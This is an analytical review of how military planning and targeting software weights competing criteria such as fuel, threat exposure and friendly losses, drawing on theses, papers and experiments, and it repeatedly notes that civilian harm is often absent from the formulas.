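*Military Aircraft Routing with Multi-Objective Network Optimization and Simulation* (Puustinen, 2013), a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, comes closest to the procedure that decision analysts recommend. It presents software that plans a strike aircraft's route to a target and back using four criteria: the distance flown, the fuel used, the distance flown within reach of ground-based air defences and the distance flown within reach of enemy fighters. The decision-maker states how much more of one criterion they would accept for a given reduction in another, and these answers determine the weights. Puustinen doesn't divide the criteria by their ranges, so the ratio of two weights is the rate at which the decision-maker would trade one criterion for the other.

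In the example mission, the decision-maker considers the two threats equally bad. He would fly ten extra nautical miles to avoid one mile under either threat, and burn ten extra pounds of fuel to shorten the route by a mile. This gives weights of 1 for each threat, 0.1 for distance and 0.01 for fuel. He would therefore burn 100 extra pounds of fuel to avoid one mile under threat.

The first route runs for nearly 50 miles within reach of ground-based defences, partly before the aircraft has released its weapon. Puustinen suggests that the decision-maker might object to this because it puts the whole mission at risk. Puustinen then raises the weight on ground-based threats from 1 to 3, and the software finds a different route that starts from a different base.

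| | Weight of 1 on ground-based threats | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 412.6 nautical miles | 449.8 nautical miles |
| Fuel | 7,481 lb | 8,829 lb |
| Within reach of ground-based defences | 49.8 nautical miles | 24.5 nautical miles |
| Within reach of enemy fighters | 81.9 nautical miles | 109.1 nautical miles |
| Flight time | 47.1 minutes | 49.6 minutes |

The choice between these two routes changes at a weight of about 1.75. The decision-maker has to judge whether flying 25 fewer miles within reach of ground-based defences is worth flying 27 more within reach of fighters, along with a longer flight and more fuel.

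The decision-maker worries about exposure before the weapon's release, but the criterion adds up exposure on the way in and on the way out, so tripling its weight increases the penalty for both. Splitting the criterion in two would express the concern directly. The formula also counts miles under threat instead of the probability of losing the aircraft. The software checks those miles by simulating missile launches against the chosen route. If the results don't match the threat model, Puustinen corrects the model and leaves the weights alone, which keeps the forecast separate from the value judgment.

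Puustinen also points out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose one route has no exposure and uses ten units of extra fuel, a second has ten units of exposure and uses no extra fuel, and a third has six units of each. The third is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both criteria. But with weights that add up to 1, it always scores 6, while at least one of the others scores 5 or less, so no choice of weights will make the software recommend it.

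Civilian harm isn't among the four criteria, and the omission matters more here than in the Tomahawk planner because this software chooses the weapon and the launch point as well as the route. Given several possible targets, it can also choose the one with the lowest total score for distance, fuel and exposure. People living near the targets don't affect that choice unless somebody considered them before drawing up the list. The weights come from an example in Puustinen's thesis, and he doesn't present them as Finnish air force settings.

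### Weights that balance the units

In air defence, Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz, in *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance*, chose weights mainly to bring different units to a similar size. Their German Aerospace Center model assigns interceptor missiles to incoming threats and can change the assignments in flight. Its objective function has three criteria:

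- how far from the defended assets, such as a radar or a command centre, the interception is likely to happen
- how long the interceptor needs to reach the threat
- how fast the interceptor will still be flying when it gets there

Ostermann and colleagues tuned the three weights by hand as "an initial engineering approach" and don't give the exact values. They recommend similar weights for time and speed and a weight ten to a hundred times smaller for distance, so that all three terms have a similar order of magnitude. This is a sensible way to keep the criterion with the largest numbers from dominating, but it is also a value judgment, much like setting equal weights. If the model measures distance in metres, a second of flight time counts as much as 10 to 100 metres of distance from the asset. They don't report asking an air-defence officer whether that is a good exchange.

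The model also has settings for the value of each threat and asset, on a scale up to 1. It divides the time to reach a threat by the threat's value, so 40 seconds to a threat with a value of 0.1 count as 400. In a simulation with three interceptors and four threats, the software never assigned an interceptor to the threat valued at 0.1, as the designers intended.

An asset's value, by contrast, only helps determine which asset the formula treats as most at risk. The score then uses the distance to that asset without multiplying it by the asset's value. If a depot were the only asset, an officer who cut its value from 1 to 0.1 to mark it as expendable would not change the assignments.

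The objective function has no term for civilian harm. The definition of an asset includes critical infrastructure, so an operator could probably enter a power station or a town as an asset. Debris falling on people elsewhere would still have a weight of zero. The interceptors repeat the calculation once a second, which leaves little time for anyone to reconsider the weights after launch. Ostermann and colleagues plan to replace manual tuning of the weights with systematic optimisation. Someone will then have to decide what the optimised weights should achieve, such as stopping the most threats or protecting the most valuable assets.

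Two of the three researchers, Autenrieb and Ostermann, also wrote the paper on language models that describes weights as brittle. The four weights in that paper belong to the conventional formula, which they want to replace. They give a language model the same information and let it assign the interceptors without predefined weights. The aims are to protect high-priority assets, intercept threats quickly and avoid frequent reassignments.

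These aims still conflict, and the language model has to trade them off. Anyone who knows the weights in the conventional formula can calculate how many metres a step in priority is worth, but an analyst would have to infer the language model's trade-off from its choices, and that trade-off might vary between situations. Some preset judgments also remain, because somebody still has to decide which assets have high priority.

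### How the published models compare

The table adds four models from earlier sections. It covers only models that produce a score or a ranking.

| Model | Weights and their source | Harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Dillenburger | 3/4 and 1/4, as an illustration | Weighted term or limit, counted in objects |
| Newman and colleagues | Order of priority from interviews with naval officers and officials | Absent |
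| Puustinen | 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, from an example decision-maker's trade-offs | Absent |
| Ostermann and colleagues | Tuned by hand, exact values not printed | No separate term |
| Autenrieb and Ostermann, conventional formula | Four positive weights, to be tuned | No separate term |
| Vidra and colleagues | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as defaults | No separate term |
| Mammadov and colleagues | 1 and 1, by leaving out multipliers | Absent |
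| Ozdemir | Judgments of planning experts | Absent, with legitimacy assumed |
| Maathuis and Ambtman | Specialists' comparisons of criteria in pairs | Weighted term for proportionality |

Seven of the nine models have no separate term for civilian harm, and none puts a weight on a civilian death. Of the other two, Dillenburger counts objects, and Maathuis and Ambtman score proportionality. The sources of the weights range from interviews with officers to an engineer's tuning. Consulting military experts didn't guarantee that a model would count civilian harm. Ozdemir consulted them and left it out, as did Newman and colleagues, while Maathuis and Ambtman, whose specialists included a military lawyer, put it in.

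Nine models are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and they aren't a random sample. Most are research models, which often simplify a problem to test a method of solving it. An armed force that adopted one could add criteria, change the weights or check civilian harm in a separate step.

### Tools in service

After demonstrations to senior officers, the US Navy hired a contractor to build the Tomahawk planner into the operational system. Newman and colleagues don't give that version's settings, so their article doesn't show whether the Navy kept the eight objectives in the same order.

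The US military's official method for estimating collateral damage uses thresholds instead of a weighted score. Dillenburger describes the 2009 version, issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Planners draw a circle around the aim point with a radius that depends on the weapon. If the circle contains nothing they need to protect, the strike gets a low collateral damage rating. Otherwise they move to the next of five levels and examine the strike in more detail. A strike that still endangers something at the fifth level gets a high rating.

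The commander sees the estimate and decides whether the target is worth the risk, so the method sets no fixed trade-off between civilian harm and military gain. It does include preset judgments about how much risk is acceptable at each level, and these determine which strikes get closer attention.

The US military's tool for supply airdrops, by contrast, did use a weighted sum, and Dillenburger prints the formula. A falling bundle can weigh thousands of pounds and can kill people or damage buildings. The tool compares the area of the objects on the ground with the area where the bundles are likely to land, and it multiplies the area of each object by a weight:

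$$\text{weight} = 2 - \frac{\text{distance of the object from the centre}}{\text{radius of the landing area}}$$

The formula counts an object at the centre at twice its area and an object at the edge at its actual area. The type of object does not affect the count, so by default a pond counts as much as an occupied house of the same size at the same distance, and a pond ten times larger counts ten times as much. The designers may not have intended to equate houses with ponds.

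In a 2011 thesis that Dillenburger summarises, Cammarano proposed letting planners give each object its own weight, so that a house could count for more than a pond. The tool would also report the risk to each object separately, for commanders who would rather not assign weights. The weights make the problem harder to solve by eye. Dillenburger estimates that a skilled planner's guess would carry 14 percent more collateral risk than the best solution when all objects count equally, and often at least 20 percent more when their weights differ.

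Much less is public about newer systems that recommend targets or weapons across a whole force. The US Army's artillery software, AFATDS, handles requests for fire according to priorities that units enter, so its settings probably differ between headquarters. The Army has tested FIRESTORM, which matches targets with weapons. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes a tool that recommends how to assign forces to tasks. The weights for FIRESTORM and Maven's recommender don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't calculate an exchange rate or tell whether civilian harm is a weighted term, a limit, a separate check or missing.

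## Who chooses the weights?

In the paper procedure that planning software replaces, a staff writes the weights in a table, and anyone in the room can redo the arithmetic. Software can get its weights from engineers, survey respondents or the owners of units and weapons. If the software learns from data, it may apply a trade-off that nobody wrote down.

### The staff decision matrix

US Army staffs compare plans in a table called a decision matrix. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in Army Chemical Review, describes the method. The staff develops the criteria and the commander approves them. The staff then ranks the plans on each criterion, giving 1 to the best, 2 to the next best and so on. It multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each plan. The plan with the lowest total is rated best.

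Staffs often get the weighting wrong. In one of Schropfer's examples, plan A ranks better on the more important of two criteria and plan B ranks better on the other. The lower total wins, so the more important criterion should get the larger weight, which makes a poor rank on it add more to the total. A staff that mistakenly puts a weight of 2 on the less important criterion gets totals of 5 for plan A and 4 for plan B, and recommends plan B when it should recommend plan A.

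Another example gives one criterion too much weight. The table shows each plan's rank and, in brackets, the weighted rank.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 6 | 1 (6) | 2 (12) |
| More important | 3 | 2 (6) | 1 (3) |
| Less important | 2 | 2 (4) | 1 (2) |
| Least important | 1 | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Total | | 18 | 18 |

Plan B is better on three of the four criteria, but the plans tie because the fourth has a weight of 6, equal to the other three weights combined. With a weight of 5, plan A would total 17 and plan B 16, so plan B would win. With a weight of 7, plan A would total 19 and plan B 20, so plan A would win. Few officers could explain why a criterion deserves a 7 and not a 5. Ranks make a weight even harder to justify because they hide the size of a difference. When a staff compares two plans, the one that would kill more civilians gets a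 2 whether the difference is one death or a hundred, so nobody can work out how many lives the matrix equates with an hour.

The U.S. Army has also had to correct its official instructions. In April 2016, it replaced the decision-making chapter of *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) and, according to the change notice, corrected "errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), known as FM 5-0, later superseded that chapter. FM 5-0 was still the governing text in November 2023, when Kuczynski (2023) introduced a handbook to go with it in *Military Decision-Making Process*.

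The US Marine Corps teaches its commanders to take a larger part. In *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a planning-course lesson from Marine Corps University, the commander specifies the criteria himself before the staff wargames the plans. He lists tempo, risk, logistics, political and international considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties. Civilian deaths aren't on the list, though they could be counted under politics or risk. Another of the university's lessons, *6-16 Rank Comparison*, adds up the ranks without weights, so every criterion counts equally.

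A commander who approves a criterion hasn't necessarily approved its weight. For example, "friendly casualties" could be on the approved list with a weight of 2 or a weight of 6.

Commanders may also have less influence in practice than on paper. A writer for the US National Defense University Press (NDU Press, 2018) argues that their role in the process has shrunk greatly, and that staffs now prepare briefings for them at almost every step. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired Army major, draws on his experience of teaching the process to describe staffs that habitually produce one plan on instruction, "with two throwaways". The weights hardly matter if two of the three plans are not serious options. Both writers are critics of the process, and well-run staffs may do better. But a fair comparison would set software against the matrix as staffs actually use it, and they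 sometimes fill it in after the choice has been made.

### Engineers

Engineers often try out weights until the results look right. The weights for the German interceptor model and the reward formulas for self-driving cars were set this way.

An engineer who tunes weights needs some measure of success, and that measure is a second objective function. Suppose the engineer runs 100 simulated missions and counts the targets destroyed. Any weight on civilian harm makes the software reject some attacks that would have destroyed a target, so lowering that weight tends to raise the count. If the engineer doesn't also count civilian deaths, tuning will push the weight towards zero, even though the engineer never decided that civilians don't matter.

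Exact weights arguably matter less than this suggests. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple weighted sums could outperform human judges even with random weights, provided that someone had chosen the right inputs. Human judges are bad at combining inputs, even though they are good at identifying which ones matter.

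This supports using a formula, but it doesn't justify being careless about the weights in a military one. One of Dawes's examples combined students' grades and test scores to predict how their teachers would rate them. Good grades and good test scores tend to go together, so most weightings rank students in much the same order. But a commander usually has to trade speed against safety when choosing between plans, because the faster plan is more dangerous to somebody.

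### Survey respondents

Researchers can also get weights by asking people. A Finnish team asked two air force commanders for theirs directly. Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville instead collected moral judgments and searched for the weights that best reproduced them.

Their first attempt, with US Army funding, was the Metric of Evil, a model meant to tell commanders which of two courses of action was the lesser evil. Reed and Jones describe it. The model counts 27 consequences, from deaths to broken treaties, and calculates

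$$E = \sum_i w_i \, n_i^{D} \, m_i^{F}$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of consequence $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $m_i$ depends on whether the consequence was intended or only foreseen. The exponent $D$ sets how much each further harm adds, and $F$ sets how much intention matters.

Reed and Jones asked 35 people, 20 from the Army and 15 academics or religious professionals, to judge actions in historical cases. One question was whether the United States or the Taliban had acted more evilly in the war in Afghanistan. The weights that best matched the answers were 90 percent for civilian deaths, 7 percent for captured or missing civilians and 3 percent for captured or missing enemy troops. The other 24 consequences had zero weight. A wounded civilian therefore counted for less than a captured enemy soldier, which is unlikely to be what the experts believed. Four case studies were probably too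 few to separate the effects of 27 consequences, and Reed and Jones warn against generalising from so little data.

The best-fitting value of $D$ was 0.5, so a hundred deaths count only ten times as much as one. This resembles the numbness to large numbers that Slovic described. Weights fitted to people's judgments reproduce people's failings as well as their values.

The designers made the weights "immune to user alteration". This prevents a commander from adjusting them to make a favoured plan win, but also from correcting them after noticing that wounded civilians are given no weight. The designers have not declared the model fit for practical use.

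Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, replaced consequences with four principles: sparing civilians, necessity, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. The model adds up the weights of the principles that each plan violates and recommends the plan with the lower total. (The rule as printed picks the higher total, presumably by mistake.)

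Reed and colleagues did some of the weighting before the survey began. They drew the principles from four sources and gave the law of armed conflict and just war theory twice as many points as medical ethics and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties. The model included only principles with at least four points out of six, so it left out avoiding harm to combatants, which got two. That principle would have tied with necessity if all four sources had counted equally.

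Of the survey's 141 respondents, 51 placed themselves in a category for people with military experience or government jobs, 35 in one for the humanities, counselling and religious work, and 55 in neither. The first two groups counted as experts. Everyone judged six fictional scenarios, each setting one principle against another.

In one scenario, enemy troops have occupied a border village. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian casualties, which counts in the model as a violation of the duty to spare civilians. An air strike on the enemy's base would cause 5,000 combatant casualties and no civilian ones, but it could escalate a conflict between two nuclear powers. The strike counts as a violation of proportionality. Respondents could rate either plan as clearly or somewhat preferable on ethical grounds, or choose neither.

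The researchers tried 625 combinations of weights, then made small random changes to the best one. The weights that matched the experts most closely were 1.00 for sparing civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for the prospect of success.

Reed and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting disagreements from agreements and dividing by the total. Every score was negative, so disagreements outnumbered agreements. The right-hand column shows each score as the share of judgments that matched an expert's.

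| Who or what judged the scenarios | Score | Matching judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Model with fitted weights | −0.065 | 47% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 38% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36% |
| Model that counts only civilian harm | −0.378 | 31% |
| Model with equal weights | −0.644 | 18% |

The military experts' answers matched other experts' answers barely more often than random answers did, so it isn't clear whose values the fitted weights represent.

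Reed and colleagues consider the fitted model "rather accurate" because it matched the experts more often than the experts matched one another. But a model can do this without moral insight, because always giving the most popular answer will match more people in a divided group than a typical member does. The researchers also fitted and scored the model on the same six scenarios, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown. The equal-weights model did badly because each plan violates one principle, which makes every scenario a tie.

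The study's other main finding is that no principle, not even sparing civilians, completely overshadowed the rest, and the experts' answers support this. The model that counts only civilian harm ranks the plan that spares civilians first in three scenarios and rates the plans equal in the other three. It matched 31 percent of the experts' judgments across all six scenarios, so the experts chose to spare civilians at most 62 percent of the time in the three without ties.

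The fitted weights, by contrast, rank sparing civilians above the other three principles combined, because violating those three adds up to 0.90, less than the 1.00 for harming civilians. But weights of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 would have produced the same six answers, since each answer depends only on which of two weights is larger. Under those weights, the other three principles add up to 1.50 and outweigh sparing civilians. The survey could therefore determine only the order of the principles, not how much more one matters than another.

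The choice of scenarios also affects the weights. When Reed and colleagues refitted the Metric of Evil to the new survey, civilian casualties accounted for 51 percent of its assessment and the destruction of friendly utilities for around 40 percent. They acknowledge that a principle's importance may vary with the situation, and that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan.

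### Unit owners

DARPA's *ACK* describes Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, a program that has tried a marketplace in which the people who control ships, aircraft and weapons can influence the trade-offs. A kill chain is a fixed sequence from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it. A kill web assembles that sequence from whatever is available in space, in the air, on land, at sea or in computer networks.

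The software borrows from e-commerce by treating commanders with a task to carry out as consumers, and units that can provide a sensor, a weapon or support as suppliers. The two exchange bids and offers, and the software combines the offers into options for the commander to compare. Suppliers can offer an effect on a target without revealing how they would achieve it, which protects secret capabilities.

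This example is invented because DARPA gives no pricing formula and describes the language of bids and offers as still under study. An air commander needs to stop a cruise missile. A destroyer offers an interceptor at a price of 30 because it has few left to protect itself. A fighter squadron offers two aircraft at 20 because they would have to leave a patrol. If the software minimises price, it sends the fighters. Each supplier sets its price according to how much it thinks its own mission would suffer, so the suppliers have in effect chosen the relative weight of the destroyer's safety and the patrol.

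DARPA acknowledges that it is hard to weigh the "value" or "cost" of helping another domain against a domain's current work, because each domain has its own authorities and missions. A unit that asks too much may get to keep its missiles without the financial loss that a seller would suffer in ordinary commerce. Somebody therefore has to define what one point of price means and check that a point from the Navy is worth the same as a point from the Air Force, which reintroduces a central choice of weights.

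The people who live near the target aren't consumers or suppliers, so nobody bids on their behalf. Harm to them affects the price only if a supplier includes it or a rule requires it. If suppliers hide their methods, a commander may find it harder to judge the harm independently.

The Air Force used the software in a live demonstration in 2020. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), the software analysed thousands of options against incoming threats and recommended the "best" one to the mission commander. After he selected it, other systems scrambled fighters and intercepted the cruise missiles. DARPA's account doesn't explain what made an option the best. The commander made the final choice, but the software had already discarded the other options on grounds he may not have known.

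### Training

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and learns to choose those that earn the highest total reward. An engineer still writes the reward function, so some of the trade-offs remain visible. If the function subtracts 1 point for each minute of delay and 3 for each civilian death, one death counts as much as three minutes of delay.

Other training settings can change that rate. Engineers usually discount later rewards, so a result counts for less the later it comes. With a discount of 1 percent a minute, a death an hour from now counts 55 percent as much as a death now, or as much as 1.6 minutes of immediate delay. An engineer may choose the discount because it makes training run smoothly, without thinking about casualties.

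Software can also learn from examples of human judgment, and the result can be readable. Reed and Jones describe MedEthEx, a program that learned from the judgments of medical ethics experts. It produced the rule that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision when the decision isn't fully autonomous and would either cause any violation of the duty not to harm or seriously violate the duty to help. A hospital could debate a rule like that and reject it.

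A language model may have no rule to debate. Developers train it on text and usually also on people's ratings of its answers, few of which concern military plans. If a staff asks it to rank courses of action, the ranking implies an exchange rate between lives and minutes that no engineer or officer chose. A prompt telling the model to give great importance to civilian lives is as vague as an importance weight.

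An analyst can still estimate the model's exchange rate between deaths and time. Suppose the model ranks a plan that kills nobody above one that kills one person but is three minutes faster. The analyst increases the time saved until the ranking flips. If it flips at 20 minutes, the model treats one death as equal to 20 minutes in that scenario. This test gives a rate as well as an order because it varies the amounts, which the survey scenarios of Reed and colleagues did not do. The analyst then has to repeat the test with more deaths, different wording and the plans in reverse order. If the answer keeps changing, the model has no stable exchange rate for anyone to approve.

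### Approval and review

Several people may examine planning software before a commander uses it, but they can all miss the weights. The armed force that orders the software writes the requirements. If these require only that the tool consider time, losses and civilian harm, engineers can meet them with any positive weights. Testers can check that the software finds the plan with the best score and that its forecasts are accurate, but they can't fail it for having the wrong weights unless someone has specified the right ones. The Tomahawk planner came closer to a proper review, since its order of priorities came from interviews with naval officers and senior officials.

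Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. It is debatable whether a planning tool counts as a means or method of warfare. Even if it does, a lawyer can find its use lawful without deciding whether a death should count as much as three minutes or thirty minutes.

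The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software that only recommends plans to a staff.

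Neither the protocol nor the directive requires anyone to show a commander a planning tool's weights or get the commander's approval for them. Commanders approve the criteria in the paper-based staff procedure that Schropfer describes, but that procedure doesn't oblige a software supplier to reveal its settings. Higher authorities can also limit expected civilian deaths, which rules out some plans but doesn't set a weight for comparing the rest.

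Reed and Jones hold designers responsible for making a tool's limits clear. While developing software for hospital managers, they found that users tend to treat a red or green display as a certain conclusion, and they admit they have no well-tested remedy. Showing the commander a list of weights would help only a little unless it also gave the ranges.

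## Can commanders set and change the weights, and does it help?

Some tools hide their weights, some display them but don't allow changes, and others let the user adjust them. Even an adjustable tool gives a commander little control if a plan is due in thirty seconds, or if nobody has explained how raising a weight from 0.2 to 0.3 will change the plan. Researchers have tried adjustable weights in two small experiments. Students in Massachusetts adjusted the priorities while running a mission. In the other experiment, with Finnish air force officers, commanders set the weights before handing the planning to their staffs.

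### Choosing priorities during a mission

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed drone. Most participants were MIT students, and only one had served in the military. The vehicles had to search for ten hidden targets, track them and attack the hostile ones. Software assigned these tasks to the vehicles, and participants accepted, rejected or changed its schedules. Participants also identified each target and approved or refused every weapon launch.

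Ten participants worked with a fixed formula that favored assigning as many tasks as possible, especially urgent ones, and minimizing the time lost switching tasks between vehicles. Another ten could select one of five priorities at a time: covering new ground, carrying out searches the participant had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The last ten could select any combination of the five.

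Selecting a priority gave it a weight of 1.0. An unselected priority kept a weight of 0.05, so it still had a small influence on the plan. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected. At 0.05, each planned strike would have raised the score slightly, which would have favored adding one whenever the armed drone had no higher-scoring task. Selecting this priority therefore both allowed the software to plan attacks and raised the score of plans that included them.

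In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the master's thesis on the same experiment, Clare (2010) writes that the designers chose these numbers after pilot tests to produce behaviour that users would find intuitive. Participants could decide which priorities counted, but not their relative weights.

Each participant ran two missions of 20 minutes. In one, the orders stayed the same throughout: track every target and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

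1. Cover as much area as possible, and don't destroy anything.
2. Search two particular quarters of the map, track known targets as a second priority, and still don't destroy anything.
3. Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets, in that order of priority.
4. Destroy all hostile targets.

Participants could not express the third set of orders with either adjustable interface. Ticking all three priorities in one interface made them equal, while the other allowed only one priority, so participants had to ignore the other two.

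The table gives averages from Clare. In cells with two figures, the first is for the mission with unchanging orders and the second is for the mission with changing orders.

| | Fixed formula | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 72%, 90% | 87%, 91% | 84%, 89% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 80%, 70% | 75%, 85% | 95%, 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 40%, 47% | 63%, 77% | 65%, 90% |
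| Participants' confidence in their plans, from 1 to 5 | 2.6, 2.6 | 2.9, 2.8 | 3.7, 3.2 |
| Participants' rating of their own performance, from 1 to 5 | 2.8, 3.0 | 3.1, 3.2 | 3.9, 3.7 |
| Changes of priority per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, which Clare and colleagues measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking them and hostile targets destroyed. But with ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. When the orders stayed the same, the fixed-formula group found 72 percent of the targets, while the other groups found 87 and 84 percent.

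Participants who could combine priorities had better situational awareness (their grasp of what was going on) on some measures than those with the fixed formula. They answered more questions about the mission correctly and were better at relabelling unknown targets as friendly or hostile when new intelligence arrived. Clare and colleagues suggest that managing the goals kept them more involved in the mission.

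### Refusing strikes one at a time

The participants with the fixed formula couldn't tell the software to stop planning attacks. During the ten minutes when the orders forbade attacks, the software kept opening windows that requested permission to fire. All ten participants pressed the cancel button at least once in that mission, and nine pressed it at least twice. Across all the missions with adjustable priorities, the button was pressed only once.

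Cancelling also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. Many participants never changed it back, even after the orders allowed attacks. Clare blames the interface and the training, and leaves this group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission.

The unwanted strikes may have affected other results too. In the fourth minute, the fixed-formula group took about 22 seconds to answer a question, while the other groups took about 9, perhaps because the fixed-formula group was busy refusing attacks. The cancel button also created extra unknown targets, which may have lowered that group's relabelling score. But the group also relabelled fewer targets correctly in the other mission, where the orders allowed attacks from the start.

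A right of veto was therefore a clumsy substitute for changing the formula, but it worked, in that nobody in the fixed-formula group approved a forbidden strike.

Three people in the one-priority group destroyed a target while the orders forbade it. The software planned attacks only if the user selected attacking as the priority, and it couldn't fire without approval, so these participants apparently made the same mistake twice. Clare can't tell whether inexperience, poor training or poor design was to blame. The group may have made these mistakes because it had to switch priorities about every 42 seconds on average, which gave it more opportunities to go wrong. The result could also be chance. If three of the 30 participants would have broken the rules whichever interface they had, all three would land in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

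The one-priority group also did best when the orders were to find new targets. Its members found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.8 and 5.9 in the other groups. A single priority suits orders with a single aim, but it makes prohibitions easy to forget.

### Confidence

Participants who could combine priorities were more confident in their plans and rated their own performance higher than the other two groups did, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the plans the software produced.

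Clare ran about 36 statistical tests, enough to produce about two false positives by chance, and so also applied a stricter standard. Under that standard, the combination group's confidence and performance ratings were still significantly higher than the fixed-formula group's, but the differences in situational awareness were no longer significant. The best-supported benefit of adjustable priorities in this experiment is that people felt better about their work, which could be a drawback if it makes them check plans less carefully.

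It is also hard to say what caused the differences between the groups, because the fixed formula used different criteria from the adjustable ones as well as locked weights. Clare and colleagues chose the five adjustable criteria because they related directly to the measures they would use to judge the participants. A fixed formula with the same five criteria and sensible weights might have done equally well. Clare and colleagues also leave open whether the participants simply set better weights than the original formula's designers had.

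Changing the orders had a clearer effect than changing the interface. Across all three groups, participants found 90 percent of the targets when the orders changed every five minutes and 81 percent when they didn't. The changing orders may have helped by frequently reminding participants of the goal. The targets also followed different routes in the two missions, so one mission may have been easier.

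### Who decides how much risk to take?

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six participants planned missions for several drones before take-off. Some of the interfaces had sliders for the weights on five criteria: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and time. The instructions encouraged participants to aim for high target value and a short mission, and the best plans on those two criteria came from an interface with a fixed formula. This result seems at first to count against giving users control.

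In an invented example, one plan destroys targets worth 90 points in 40 minutes, with a 30 percent chance of losing a drone. Another destroys targets worth 85 points in 45 minutes, with a 5 percent chance of losing one. A participant who wants to keep the drone could sensibly choose the second plan, but would look like a poor planner if judged only on target value and time, because the first plan is better on both.

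In discussions after the experiment, the participants confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than value and time. A test that counts only value and time gives risk a weight of zero, a judgment these participants seem to have rejected. They gave the highest rating to the interface that offered the most control over the formula, and they trusted its plans more.

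The study's instructions emphasised value and speed, but the participants also applied their own preferences. Whether that was good judgment or disobedience depends on what whoever gave the orders wanted. An operator with a slider can correct a formula that leaves out risk, but can also override the commander's view of how much risk is acceptable, and the commander may never find out.

### Sending the weights down the chain of command

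Commanders can instead set the weights themselves and send them to the staff with their orders. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Finnish Air Force in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, hoping to stop the commander's intent from changing as it passes from one headquarters to the next. They cite a 1997 study in which Shattuck and Woods observed that army company commanders failed to follow their battalion commander's intent. Subordinates can already check their understanding by explaining the orders back to their superior, but doing this at every level may take too long.

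Two commanders who lead air operations as part of their official duties took part. Each stated his intent and set the weights for two operations to defend airspace and a ground target, and staff officers did the planning. The defenders had 16 fighters against an enemy with one and a half times as many aircraft. The formula's three criteria were own aircraft lost, enemy aircraft destroyed and missiles fired.

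Each plan specified how close the fighters could get to the enemy, the range at which they would launch missiles and the distance between groups of four aircraft. Combining the options for each group produced 2,041 plans. Five experts set rules that ranked all the plans on each criterion, and the software converted the rankings linearly into scores.

The weights therefore trade places in one ranking for places in another, so nobody can calculate from them how many missiles an aircraft is worth. The formula counts a one-place drop in the survival ranking the same whether the lower-ranked plan is expected to lose one more aircraft or the same number. A commander who thinks in aircraft and missiles may not realise this.

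### Five ways to ask for a weight

Each commander gave his weights by five elicitation methods:

- Direct weighting asks for the weights outright.
- Swing weighting usually gives 100 points to the most valuable swing from worst to best, and fewer to the others.
- SMART usually gives the least important criterion 10 points and asks how many more the others deserve.
- AHP asks how much more important one criterion is than another, for each pair.
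- SMARTER asks only for the order of importance and calculates the weights from that.

These are the weights Commander A gave for the first operation. The last column divides the weight on survival by the weight on missiles. It shows how many places in the missile ranking count as much as one place in the survival ranking.

| Method | Survival | Kills | Missiles | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
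| Direct | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Swing | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| SMART | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 6.1 |
| AHP | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| SMARTER | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 5.5 |

The same officer, considering the same operation, gave survival a weight from 0.47 to 0.78, depending on the method. The exchange rate between survival and missiles varied by a factor of almost five. However, every method ranked the criteria in the same order for both commanders in both operations.

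With SMARTER, the method itself provides the numbers. For $n$ criteria, the one ranked in place $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

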